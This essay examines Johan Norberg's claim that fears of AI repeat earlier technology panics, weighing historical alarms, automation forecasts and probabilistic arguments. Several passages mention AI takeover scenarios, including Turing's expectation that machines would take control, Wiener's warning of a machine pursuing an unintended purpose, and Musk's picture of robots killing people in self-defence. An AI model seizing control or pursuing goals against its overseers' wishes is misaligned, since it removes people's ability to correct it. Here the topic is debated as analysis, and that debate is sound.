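# Johan Norberg's argument that AI fears repeat historical technology panics

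## What Norberg says about AI and earlier technology scares

Johan Norberg is a Swedish author and historian of ideas who has spent much of his career arguing that the world has grown richer and healthier, and that fear of change is one of the main threats to that progress. He thinks people fear artificial intelligence (AI) too much. He makes the familiar argument that earlier inventions also set off technology panics (widespread alarms about a new technology that later prove false or greatly exaggerated), and that the alarm about AI looks like another. Norberg discussed AI and automation in several very short videos between 2017 and 2019. His broader argument about why people resist new things, and what they lose by doing so, comes from his books and from interviews he has given since.

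Norberg is a senior fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. The short biography *Johan Norberg* on the website Libertarianism.org lists, among more than twenty books, *In Defense of Global Capitalism* (2003), *Progress* (2016), *Open* (2020) and *The Capitalist Manifesto* (2023). *Peak Human*, on why golden ages end, was published in 2025. A press release by Hawkins (2021), *Johan Norberg's New & Improved Web Series Debuts November 17*, also lists a master's degree from Stockholm, twelve documentary films and several prizes from free-market bodies, including one named after Julian Simon, the economist who won a famous bet against a forecast of scarcity. Norberg therefore comes to AI as an advocate of open markets who already has a general view of progress, though this doesn't make him wrong about AI.

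"Fear of AI" covers at least three worries, and Norberg's material touches on all of them. The first is that the technology damages minds and morals by making its users stupid, lonely or violent. The second is mass technological unemployment, a lasting loss of jobs because machines take over work faster than new work appears. The third is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain power over people against their will, possibly to the point of human extinction. These worries are easy to confuse, since a joke about robot overlords can refer to any of them. But a bank clerk keeping her job is poor evidence about whether a machine could overpower its makers, so it matters which fear Norberg is addressing each time.

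### The "Dead Wrong" videos

Most of what Norberg said about AI between 2015 and 2020 comes from "Dead Wrong", a weekly web series that ran in those years. Free To Choose Network's *Dead Wrong® with Johan Norberg*, the producer's page for the series, lists 172 episodes and around 10 million views. Hawkins, writing for the same producer a year later, puts the views at more than 15 million. The last nine episodes run between 75 and 118 seconds. Norberg states a popular belief as though he held it, pronounces it dead wrong, and explains why. He uses this format for robots as well as for vaccine scares, tariffs and the predicted extinction of insects. The written descriptions are even shorter and usually give only the belief and the verdict, leaving the reasons to the video, so they are firm evidence of which fears Norberg rejects but patchy evidence of why.

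In *Dead Wrong: Attack of the Cash Machines*, published on 8 November, Norberg (2017) asks whether viewers remember how cash machines replaced all the bank tellers in the 1970s, then says the same thing is now happening in every industry. The words "Dead Wrong" in the title presumably apply to both claims. This is the clearest argument from precedent in the series: people expected a machine to eliminate an occupation, it did not, and viewers should remember that when someone says robots will take everyone else's jobs.

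An episode called "Chess and Computers", which dates from early January 2018 judging by its place in the weekly sequence, is about a program that taught itself chess and after four hours beat the best chess computer 28 to 0. (This was evidently AlphaZero, built by Google's DeepMind laboratory.) The episode disputes the belief that our robot overlords have arrived and that humans have nothing left to contribute. Despite the mention of overlords, this is a fear about usefulness, and so mostly about work. Norberg's reply, as Free To Choose Network summarises it, is that computers and AI "still lack one vital element", which the summary doesn't name. Whatever the element is, the reply depends on a limit of the machines of 2018 rather than on the history of false alarms. If machines gain that element, the reply will fail, but the truth of the bank teller story won't be affected.

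Norberg (2018) returned to the subject of jobs on 31 January in *Dead Wrong: Drones*, which addresses the fear that drones will replace planes, pilots will lose their work, and soon we will all be out of a job. The flaw is easy to see even without the video, because the loss of one trade does not imply the loss of all of them. Norberg can reject this fear without denying that pilots suffer, and elsewhere he accepts that machines destroy jobs. IEA's *Book review*, a review of *The Capitalist Manifesto* from a free-market institute in London, reports him as arguing that automation and productivity gains eliminated far more Western factory jobs than free trade did, and that such losses are no bad thing. But he rejects the idea that they lead to permanent mass unemployment.

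Norberg (2018) devotes an episode, *Dead Wrong: Killer Robots*, published on 14 November, to AI takeover. He disputes the view of Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who had called AI "more dangerous than nukes". In Norberg's paraphrase, Musk expects super robots to think of people as rivals, kill them in self-defence and take over the world. Norberg answers, "He's Dead Wrong". The producer, Free To Choose Network, also released the episode under the title "Will the Robots Kill Us?", where it adds that science fiction fans "will have to keep on imagining".

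The line about science fiction is the closest either description comes to giving a reason, and it is not a historical one. Norberg compares the fear that robots will take jobs to earlier fears about the cash machine. For the fear that robots will seize power, he names no earlier machine that people expected to overpower them and that then failed to. Calling that scenario science fiction means it is far-fetched, which may be right, but that is a separate claim from saying that earlier scares came to nothing. The verdict that Musk is dead wrong is also very strong. He was warning of a danger, and such a warning can be sound even if the disaster never comes. He is dead wrong only if the danger is negligible, and nothing in either description establishes that.

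Norberg and Musk disagree about AI without a grudge, and they agree about much else. Norberg later used Musk as his example of what one innovator can do for the world in the right surroundings. Reason's *Johan Norberg* quotes a tweet in which Musk called *The Capitalist Manifesto* "an excellent explanation" of why capitalism succeeds and is morally right.

"More Robots, More Problems?" followed in October 2019. Free To Choose Network's description cites a new report predicting that 47% of all jobs will be automated by 2030, and says Norberg responds that people misread the report and overstate the effects of automation. He also suggests that another story, which almost nobody tells, could be more harmful than automation itself, but the description doesn't say what that story is. Norberg again doesn't appear to rely on historical precedent, since his complaint is about how people read a forecast.

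Norberg discusses technology's effects on minds and morals in a handful of episodes about screens and the internet, none of them about AI. He rejects the beliefs that social media makes young people depressed and that internet users hear only their own opinions, and he questions a president's claim that gruesome video games cause mass shootings. Free To Choose Network describes the episodes on games and social media. The most revealing episode concerns a senior British surgeon who said that students were losing the ability to stitch because they spent too much time in front of screens. According to the episode's description, the surgeon got so much attention because he combined two favourite pastimes, "worrying about screens and complaining about the young". This attributes the alarm to the habits of the people who are alarmed, which is close to a general theory of technology panics.

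### Umbrellas, bicycles and genetically modified crops

Norberg explained the theory at more length in August 2022, in an interview with Walker-Werth and Walker-Werth (2022), *Johan Norberg on Openness, Innovation, and Flourishing*. His favourite example is the umbrella. Norberg says people publicly ridiculed the first man to carry one in London. They thought it looked silly and feminine, and some accused him of being French. The coach drivers, who made their money when it rained, were the angriest. Some threw rubbish at him and some tried to run him over. He carried his umbrella for thirty years before Londoners began to ask why only he should stay dry.

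Norberg's umbrella story includes two of the three fears. The mockery was about manners, and the coachmen feared for their jobs. The third fear, that a technology will turn on its owner, does not appear in his account.

Norberg explains such behaviour in evolutionary terms. For people living on the edge of subsistence, anything new was dangerous, because an eccentric who persuaded the group to plant a different crop could starve it. He argues that this instinctive caution makes much less sense in a rich society, where "we can allow for a hundred experiments" and watch ninety-nine fail as long as the hundredth is worth having. This is a decent argument, but it holds only if the ninety-nine failures are ones that a safe and wealthy society can absorb, a condition Norberg half states himself.

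He also thinks the instinct is doing damage now, as with genetically modified crops. He says these crops could feed the world, but governments try to shut them down out of fear of what is artificial. European farmers and food companies that have put all their money into traditional methods then have a reason to support the restrictions and tell customers that only the traditional product is safe. The longer this goes on, the harder it is to reverse. So a scare can last even when the evidence doesn't support it, because by then some people earn their living from it.

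Between 2021 and 2023, Norberg made a second web series on the history of inventions. According to Free To Choose Network's episode list, *Johan Norberg's New and Improved*, people thought the bicycle would make women infertile and deform its riders, and the fork was once condemned as unmanly and satanic. Lists of past technology panics usually feature grander inventions. Norberg also has episodes on the printing press, the internet and the personal computer, but the summaries of the printing press and internet episodes describe how those inventions came about and mention no scare.

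According to Free To Choose Network's *Johan Norberg's New and Improved* (2021), both Soviets and Americans once dismissed the personal computer as an economic dead end. The example illustrates how wrong experts can be, but it fits poorly with an argument that people exaggerate what new machines will do, because they badly underrated this one.

### Fear and the end of golden ages

In *Peak Human*, Norberg extends this theme from inventions to whole civilisations. He looks at seven golden ages, from ancient Athens to the modern English-speaking world, and finds that they flourished while they were open to trade, strangers and new ideas. War, plague and famine hurt all of them, but he argues that their reaction to these crises usually ended them. On the Human Progress podcast he describes a "societal fight or flight instinct" in which frightened people retreat behind walls, hand power to a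 strong man and look for scapegoats.

China is his example of what this does to technology. Under the Song dynasty, from the tenth century to the thirteenth, it was the richest society on earth. Europe took centuries to match its iron and steel output, and its craftsmen were experimenting with water-powered textile machines some four hundred years before Britain's industrial revolution. After Mongol invasion and civil strife, the Ming dynasty took power in the fourteenth century, promising stability. In RNZ's *Decline and fall*, Norberg sums up the new rulers' attitude as "enough with all this change and innovation". By his account, they destroyed some of the machinery, let the great fleet rot in harbour, burned the maps to discourage voyages abroad, made foreign trade punishable by death and forced people to dress as their ancestors had four hundred years earlier. This brought stability,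 but also centuries of stagnation.

The spoken version is slightly oversimplified, because an early Ming emperor sent out the largest fleets of all, under the admiral Zheng He, before the court lost interest. A larger problem with applying the case to AI is that the Ming turned against trade and novelty in general, not technology in particular. They had come through a real catastrophe, and both trade and novelty upset the order they wanted. Another of Norberg's cases, the Dutch Republic in 1672, also involved a real danger. England and France had invaded when a crowd lynched the former leader Johan de Witt and ate parts of him, and Norberg concedes that the Dutch faced difficult prospects. These histories support the claim that a frightened society can do itself more harm than the thing it fears, even when the fear has good grounds. They are much weaker support for the claim that fears of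 new technology turn out to be false.

Norberg thinks we risk making the same mistake today. In RNZ's *If this is the Golden Age, how do we make the most of it?* (2025), a July radio conversation, and the article based on it, he contrasts an Athenian mindset of going out to discover things with a Spartan one of guarding what one has. He sees a rapid move towards Sparta over the past ten to fifteen years. On the podcast, he advises learning to count to ten when anxious. He is fairly relaxed about the worst case because knowledge is now spread across every continent, so he says civilisation will not end completely this time "unless we do something really bad".

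Somebody worried about AI takeover would want to question him about that clause, but the conversation moves on. The podcast, the RNZ article and the 2022 interview do not mention AI. Norberg therefore neither withdraws nor repeats the verdict of "Killer Robots" in these later statements, and he gives no sign of having changed his mind about new technology in general. His colleagues at Cato do connect AI with the history of technology. *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026), which the institute published in November, presents history as a helpful guide to a technology that threatens to upend how people live, work and think. This is Schlott's argument and is not evidence of Norberg's own view.

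### The argument in five steps

Norberg's videos and interviews together suggest the following argument about AI. It is a reconstruction from material on different subjects and from different years, and the wording is not his.

1. Major new technologies have regularly met with alarm.
2. That alarm proved false or greatly exaggerated.
3. Alarm about AI is of the same kind.
4. So alarm about AI deserves a heavy discount.
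5. Acting on the alarm would cost more than it saves.

Norberg supports the first two steps with the umbrella, the bicycle, the fork and genetically modified crops. His argument allows for some worries to have been exaggerated rather than baseless. In the 2022 interview, he grants that artificial fertiliser feeds algae in lakes and oceans and harms wildlife, and he calls this a problem that people will have to deal with. He weighs it against the two billion lives that he credits to fertiliser.

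How much of the third step is Norberg's own depends on the fear. On unemployment, he draws the comparison himself, from the cash machine to the robots in every industry. On minds and morals, he has defended screens and social media, and the reader can easily extend that defence to chatbots, but Norberg leaves the reader to do so. On AI takeover, the comparison with past scares comes from the reconstruction, while Norberg's published descriptions contain a flat denial and a remark about science fiction.

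The fourth step is deliberately milder than "Dead Wrong" because the first three steps cannot support a stronger conclusion. A run of false alarms can make the next alarm less believable, but it cannot show that the next alarm is false.

In its fifth step, the argument becomes one about policy. It conflicts with the precautionary principle, the rule that a possible serious harm justifies restriction before anyone has proved the harm. Norberg's case against such caution rests on the crops that governments don't let farmers grow and on the centuries China lost under the Ming. He has also answered the objection that worry is useful because worried people notice problems and fix them. In "Does Pessimism Work?", a "Dead Wrong" episode from January 2018, he argues that pessimism produces only short-sighted solutions.

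## What the earlier scares show

The argument begins with two historical claims, that major new technologies met with alarm and that the alarm was false or greatly exaggerated. Old warnings are easy to find, but it is harder to show that many people shared them or to decide whether they came true.

### Bad books and bad radio

Most of the warnings people now quote are about minds and morals. In the early 1470s Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe on the Venetian island of Murano, sent the Doge a polemic against the printing press. According to Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, he complained that printers sold suggestive books so cheaply that even young girls were learning sinfulness from Ovid. The Doge ignored him, and Venice became one of the great printing towns of Europe. De Strata was right that girls would read Ovid, and most people today would disagree with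 his moral judgment more than with his prediction.

Fears that novels would damage readers' minds are easier to judge, because millions of people went on reading novels without going mad. *Why do we keep panicking over tech?* (Feifer, 2018) quotes a doctor's report from 1852 of someone "incurably insane from reading novels". In 1894 a Norfolk newspaper, the Thetford and Watton Times, called the novel "a national enemy" that was sapping young minds (quoted in Littlewood, 2020, *Moral outrage about new technology risks making us a prisoner*). Parents now worry about children who won't read novels.

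Around 1930, the fear was about radio. Littlewood quotes the editor of the Milwaukee Sentinel on the "less obvious but nevertheless harmful" effects of heavy listening on adolescents, and remarks that the editor seemed to be hoping for such effects rather than reporting them. By 1965, radio was seen as something old and good that needed protection, and an expert was warning that television might hurt it.

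The internet became the subject of a scare in July 1995, when Time magazine ran a cover story on "cyberporn". The story relied on a student's study that put pornography at more than 80% of the images in parts of the network. Critics found serious flaws in the study within weeks, but Congress still passed a law against online indecency in 1996, and the Supreme Court struck down the law's main restrictions a year later. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, describes a pattern in which adults fix on a new medium, treat young people's use of it as a sickness and then try to regulate it. He argues that there is no evidence that the internet has caused society more trouble than earlier technologies did. He wrote before most of the debate over smartphones and teenage depression, which researchers have not settled,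 so fears about the internet can't yet be called simply a false alarm.

The people who collect these quotations mostly share Norberg's outlook. Feifer hosts a podcast about old scares, Littlewood ran the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs in London, and Thierer worked at the Mercatus Center, a similar organization in Virginia. Their examples show that somebody was alarmed, but a technology panic requires widespread alarm, and a monk whom the Doge ignored and an editorial in a small-town paper are weak evidence of that.

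### Trains and live wires

Some of the best-known warnings about trains may never have existed. Popular histories quote Dionysius Lardner, a Victorian science writer, as saying that passengers on fast trains would suffocate, but nobody has traced the words to anything he wrote. A Bavarian medical board supposedly warned in the 1830s that the speed would drive passengers and onlookers mad, but nobody has found its report.

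In 1825, a reviewer in the Quarterly Review, a leading British journal, wrote that people would as soon let themselves be fired off on a rocket as trust a locomotive going twice as fast as a stagecoach. He wanted Parliament to limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour. Five years later, the Liverpool and Manchester Railway was carrying passengers at up to thirty miles an hour. The reviewer had badly misjudged what the public would accept, but he was less wrong about the danger, since a locomotive killed the politician William Huskisson on the line's opening day.

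Thomas Edison gave the most famous warning about electricity. In 1889, weeks after a crowd watched a lineman die in the wires above a Manhattan street, Edison wrote that he would like to prohibit alternating current altogether. He had a commercial motive, because his company sold direct current. Alternating current won and now supplies almost every home. But the wires really were killing people in 1889, and the city began cutting down the dangerous ones that winter.

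Newport, a computer scientist who criticises social media himself, points out in *On Thomas Edison, Technophobia, and Social Media Criticism* that nobody at the time took Edison for an enemy of electricity. Edison's case is hard to reconcile with the idea that critics are frightened of the new. Newport also thinks outright fear of technology was rarer in those years than popular writers imply.

The warnings about trains and wires were mainly about accidents, which are not among the three fears about AI. Those warnings have also been the most accurate so far.

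### Scribes, horses and thinking machines

De Strata also complained that printers were ruining men like him. "The Italian writer lives like a beast in a stall," he wrote. He was right about this, since the press eventually destroyed the trade of copying books by hand.

The Luddites, the English machine-breakers of the 1810s, are the standard example of the fear about jobs, but their movement was smaller and less about technology than its reputation suggests. The government sent around 12,000 soldiers against them, though Transformer puts the number of active Luddites in the low thousands, when textiles employed as many as a million people. Fear of replacement motivated only some of them. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, find that the wool-croppers of Yorkshire clearly wanted to slow mechanisation, but that the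 Nottingham rioters cared more about low wages and working practices.

Computers revived the fear. In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief argued that computers and robots would replace workers as cars and tractors had replaced horses. Susskind (2020) calls this one of the most infamous claims in modern economic thought. American payrolls then grew from about 90 million jobs in 1983 to about 152 million in early 2020. Susskind (2025) says such worries have been wrong "time and again" since the industrial revolution.

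Serious people also said that computers themselves might act against us, which nobody of their standing said of printed books, novels, railways, electric light or radio. The usual fears about the internet concern what people do with it. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should at some stage expect machines to take control. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might pursue the purpose put into it even if people really wanted something else. Mokyr and colleagues list lost work, moral harm and an end to progress as the three main anxieties about technology since the eighteenth century. Their list does not include machines seizing power, although they mention that literature has long imagined technology getting out of control. Turing and Wiener were talking about machines that did not yet exist, so their warning is an early version of the present one and does not count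 as one that has already proved false.

### What happened to the bank tellers

Teller employment figures support Norberg's cash machine story. According to MX, a company that sells banking software, a 1973 New York Times article said the machines could replace up to 75% of tellers. Econlife (2015) repeats figures from a 2015 article by the economist James Bessen that show teller numbers rising instead. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of American cash machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000, and the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000.

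His explanation is that the machines made branches cheaper to run. According to Finch Capital, the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004, but banks responded by opening more branches, and the number of urban branches grew by 43%. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling financial products to customers they knew.

With 65% as many tellers per branch and 1.43 times as many branches, banks would have about 93% of their original number of tellers. The two changes therefore explain why ATMs didn't cause a large drop in teller jobs, but they don't fully explain the small national rise. That rise must have had another cause as well, or it may be an artifact of the data, which Bessen had to assemble from what Conversable Economist (2015) calls "an array of scattered sources".

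After 2004, the number of American bank branches rose to a peak of 90,783 in 2009, then fell by 12% by 2020. Keil and Ongena's *The demise of branch banking* links the closures to technology, but also to mergers and weak banks. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics earlier projected a decline in teller jobs, it explained that customers now deposit cheques and do much of their other banking online or by phone. Its latest figure is 339,200 tellers in 2025, about 36% below Bessen's number for 2002, and it expects another 44,700 of those jobs to disappear by 2035.

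Norberg was right about the cash machine, but bank branches had already been closing for years when he told the story in 2017. The machine took over part of a teller's job and left the rest worth paying for, but phones then took over much of what remained. The example is still a good answer to the prediction that all work will vanish, because total employment kept growing while teller jobs declined, but it offers little comfort to someone worried about a particular job.

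### The 47% forecast

Free To Choose Network doesn't name the report that Norberg said people were misreading in 2019, but the report's 47% figure almost certainly goes back to *The Future of Employment*, an Oxford paper by Frey and Osborne (2013). The 2030 date does not come from that paper, which says "perhaps a decade or two." Someone may have converted that phrase into a year, or confused the paper with a later study of employment in 2030 that Osborne co-wrote. The later study put only about a fifth of workers in occupations likely to shrink.

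Frey and Osborne took 702 occupations from a US government database of job descriptions. With a group of machine learning researchers, they went through 70 of these by hand and judged whether existing computer-controlled equipment could do every task in the job, given enough data. They then trained a statistical model on the 70 answers. The model estimated the probability that each of the 702 occupations could be automated, based on nine things computers were bad at, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 counted as high risk and employed 47% of American workers. Another 19% worked in medium-risk occupations and 33% in low-risk ones.

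To test the model, the researchers hid half of the hand-made answers and checked whether it could recover them. It scored 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This shows only that the experts' judgements followed a pattern, not whether they were right.

The paper considers only whether machines could technically take over the jobs that existed in 2010. It leaves out new jobs that might appear, and explicitly does not try to forecast how the mix of occupations will change. Later accounts omitted these limits. ITIF (2017), a Washington technology think tank, described the two men as predicting that 47% of American jobs "will be eliminated in 20 years". Even their own institution, the Oxford Martin School, wrote of a "startling prediction" in *Robot-proof* (2019).

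Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, protested that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and did not address pace. This slightly overstates their case, because in the original paper they mentioned a decade or two and said computers were likely to take over high-risk occupations "relatively soon". Readers who took the study for a forecast were careless, but its wording encouraged that reading.

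The estimate has other problems. Researchers at Mannheim and at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reworked the method using data on individual workers and got 9% and 14%. *Behind the headline number*, a critical review of the paper, objects most to the subjective step of labelling whole occupations automatable. Osborne and Frey said the waiterless restaurant chain Eatsa had confirmed their model's prediction that waiters could be automated, but Eatsa closed its restaurants in 2019. IndustryWeek compared the risk scores with job losses in each occupation up to the end of 2021 and found a correlation of only 0.26. The number of insurance underwriters, who were rated among the most at risk, had grown by 16.4%.

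So Norberg was right that people misread the 47% figure, but it is a poor example of a failed prediction. Frey and Osborne did not forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear by a certain date. Other people did forecast that loss by 2030, but that date was still eleven years away when Norberg made his video.

### The people who lived through it

Mokyr and colleagues provide the best historical support for Norberg's argument about jobs. They conclude that predictions of widespread technological unemployment were "by and large, wrong", because early machines could replace only a limited range of human activities and also created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New industries that economists of the day had failed to imagine also grew up, so a displaced weaver's child could become a telegraph operator.

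Factories wiped out handloom weaving and frame knitting quite rapidly after 1815, and the real incomes of most people who worked at home fell while factory wages rose. Mokyr and colleagues cite one estimate that British wages in the mid-1850s were less than 30% above their level in the 1780s, despite some seventy years of rapid technological change. By many estimates, they write, pay took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity. Machines did not impoverish workers for good, but weavers who feared for their own incomes were often right.

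Mokyr and colleagues still think that long-term mass unemployment is highly unlikely this time, mainly because people will keep a comparative advantage in some tasks, which will be worth leaving to them even if machines are better at most things. But they are much more worried than Norberg is in "Dead Wrong". They admit that earlier machines could not reason, read or make snap decisions, and that machines that can do these things make a different outcome "frighteningly plausible". They also expect that some workers may need redistribution to top up their wages.

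The latest American figures fit either view. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two research groups that study work, reported that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, quote the researchers as saying that employers never hired these workers, rather than laying them off. In industries that use AI heavily, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

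We would expect that pattern if AI were doing the work of junior staff. The researchers warn, however, that AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates rose and companies had hired far too many people during the pandemic. A shortfall of about 4.5% in one part of the labour market is very far from mass unemployment. It could be the start of something larger or the end of a period of excessive hiring, and we can't tell which from the totals alone.

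### Warnings that were right

A list of past warnings about technology can make them all look silly if it leaves out the sensible ones. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last forms of asbestos until 1999. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned in 1925 that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public, and the last country stopped selling it for cars only in 2021. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, and they later shared a Nobel Prize for this work.

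The usual collections omit all of these because of how their cases are selected. Feifer says that he and a colleague studied old fears about "dozens of innovations now taken for granted", a criterion that excludes leaded petrol. The phrase "technology panic" creates the same problem. By definition it covers only mistaken alarms, so a list of technology panics can't show how often alarms are mistaken.

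Norberg's best reply is that these warnings were of another kind. Predictions that a new medium would ruin the young or that a machine would end work have a poor record, but Deane, Henderson and the two chemists were specialists who identified a particular substance and a particular injury. I think this reply works for fears about minds and morals, and to a lesser extent for fears about jobs. But it also means that one has to ask what sort of warning each alarm about AI is before discounting it, and one can't tell that from the example of the umbrella.

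### Harm that people prevented

Some warnings look false in hindsight only because people acted on them. Trains are safe today partly because people feared them. In June 1889 runaway carriages killed about eighty people near Armagh, many of them children on a Sunday school outing, and within weeks Parliament had required better signalling and continuous automatic brakes on passenger trains. Electricity became safe enough to take for granted after cities buried cables, and insurers and engineers drew up wiring rules. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the gases that were destroying it.

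The millennium bug is the most disputed case. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers warned that these programs would fail when 99 became 00. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little happened. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy, which had prepared much less, also avoided disaster. Defenders of the repairs answer that programmers had found and fixed many real faults, and that countries which did little still benefited from software corrected elsewhere. The bug also caused a computer in Sheffield to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, which gave more than 150 of them wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. The danger was probably real and some of the spending was probably wasted, but nobody can know what would have happened without the repairs, so the bug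 should not be counted as a plain false alarm.

Norberg also has a good answer to the objection that precautions prevented the predicted harms, because some of those harms never arrived even though nobody tried to prevent them. The Doge did nothing about printing, and no government protected the Victorians from novels. Mokyr and colleagues mention the Swing riots of the 1830s, in which English farm workers attacked threshing machines, as one of the few occasions when political action slowed mechanisation. Even on the railways, better brakes and signals worked, while the reviewer's limit of nine miles an hour would have removed most of the benefit, although someone still had to take the danger seriously enough to require the brakes.

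## Whether past false alarms tell us anything about AI risk

Norberg's argument is strongest in a modest form. People often overrate new dangers, so widespread worry about AI is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, and those who warn about it need to offer further evidence. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, makes this case with better examples than the umbrella, because they are forecasts of catastrophe. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, thinking of nuclear war, put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s, and in 1970 the head of the Smithsonian Institution expected 75% of animal species to die out before 2000. Bailey concludes only that people should treat fears about AI with some skepticism.

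Others conclude much more from similar lists. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from a Washington think tank, calls the existential threat from AI "nonsense with no basis in fact" and describes AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts AI at the end of a line that includes nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. Bailey's conclusion follows from his examples, but simple arithmetic shows that the broader conclusion doesn't follow from such lists.

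### What an alarm is worth

Suppose 50 of 1,000 new technologies, or 5%, are seriously dangerous, and people raise the alarm about all 50 and also about 855 (90%) of the 950 harmless ones. (These numbers are illustrative.) Of the 905 technologies that people raise the alarm about, about 5.5% are dangerous. So someone who gave a technology a 5% chance of being dangerous should increase that estimate to about 5.5% after hearing the alarm.

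Norberg's point is that if people panic about nearly everything, their panic is almost no evidence of whether a technology is dangerous. But if we discount the alarm, we return to whatever we had reason to believe before we heard it, so the estimate does not fall below its initial 5%. Alarm would be a reason to think AI safer only if people worried more often about harmless technologies than about dangerous ones, and a list of false alarms can't show that.

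The result also depends on alarm being as common as Norberg implies, because alarm is stronger evidence of danger if people rarely raise it about harmless technologies. If people had raised it about only 30% of them, another illustrative figure, the same calculation would give about 15%. Several of the old warnings came from a single monk or newspaper editor, so the lower rate may be closer to the truth.

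### Twenty false alarms in a row

A defender of Norberg could answer that the history also bears on the starting figure, because the share of past alarms that came true gives a base rate. Suppose, again only for illustration, that there have been twenty comparable alarms and all were false. Under Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, if something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no true alarms in twenty, that is 1/22, or about 4.5%.

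A 1 in 22 chance is appalling if the danger is the death of everyone alive, though it would be comforting if the danger were girls reading Ovid. It would take 98 false alarms in a row to bring the chance down to 1%, and almost a million to bring it down to one in a million.

The rule is unfair to sceptics in one respect. It assumes that every possible rate of true alarms, from none to all, is equally likely, which puts the chance of disaster at one half before the first case. Few people would start there with human extinction. A sceptic who starts much lower will also finish much lower, and nobody should read 4.5% as an estimate of the risk from AI. But the sceptic's low figure then comes mostly from the starting point, so the sceptic has to defend it on grounds other than the twenty false alarms.

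### Warnings that nobody could confirm

Extinction also creates a selection effect. Nobody would be left to look back on a warning of human extinction that came true, so every such warning on record is either false or still unresolved.

As an illustration, if 1,000 worlds each faced twenty threats, and each threat had a 5% chance of killing everyone, about 360 worlds would survive all twenty. If the chance were only 0.1% per threat, about 980 would survive. In both cases, historians in the surviving worlds would record the same twenty false predictions of doom.

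Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Some think that survivors learn nothing from a clean record, since they were certain to find one whatever the risk. Others think that survival is itself evidence. On this view, with 980 surviving worlds in the safer group and about 360 in the other, a survivor who began undecided between the two should favour the safer one by odds of about 2.7 to 1. The second view seems more plausible, but odds of 2.7 to 1 are far too weak to support the verdict "Dead Wrong".

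Only Russell's forecast was about human extinction, so the selection effect does not excuse the other pessimists. A famine that killed hundreds of millions would have left billions of people to confirm that Ehrlich was right, so his failed forecast counts in full as a false alarm, and so does the Smithsonian's. Even with extinction risks, survivors can learn about a danger that never arrived by studying near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis. For AI, the equivalent would be accidents that stop well short of catastrophe.

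### A tool or something that thinks

All these calculations treat AI as one more technology on a list. The dispute over whether it belongs there is about the reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison when predicting a new one.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) put AI in a class with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, and they regard it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They think the change will be slow because many steps separate an invention from its effects. Somebody has to turn an AI model into a product, workers have to learn to use it, and firms and laws have to change around it. In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that AI could not remove these obstacles by improving its own design, because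 the obstacles lie outside the AI.

Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that warns of extinction from AI. He responded to the argument about past technology scares when he testified to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he agreed that many people who warned about earlier technologies were wrong. But he said nuclear weapons "were real" and that we treat them very differently from the internet. He argued that a system that does the sort of thinking people do could automate automation itself, which makes it "different in kind".

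AI's differences from earlier inventions matter only if they remove the reasons earlier fears proved wrong. Bicycles and cash machines could not take over because they cannot make plans, so their record reassures us about AI takeover only if AI can't make plans either. Fears of mass unemployment proved wrong because machines could do only part of what people do, which is still true but less so every year. Fears about novels and radio mostly proved wrong because young people were more resilient than their elders thought, and they presumably still are. The record is most useful for fears of this kind, though a chatbot that flatters its user tests that resilience more than a novel does. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that cases of "AI psychosis" had surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised.

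They also say that readers can accept their view of the economy without accepting their view of safety, since the arguments barely overlap. On safety, they think people can control AI without first giving it human values, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The slow spread of electricity does little to support that. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, objects that gradual early effects would not make AI continuous with earlier inventions. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* points out that the agricultural and industrial revolutions did immense harm that could last for generations, so even comparing AI with ordinary technology is less reassuring than it sounds.

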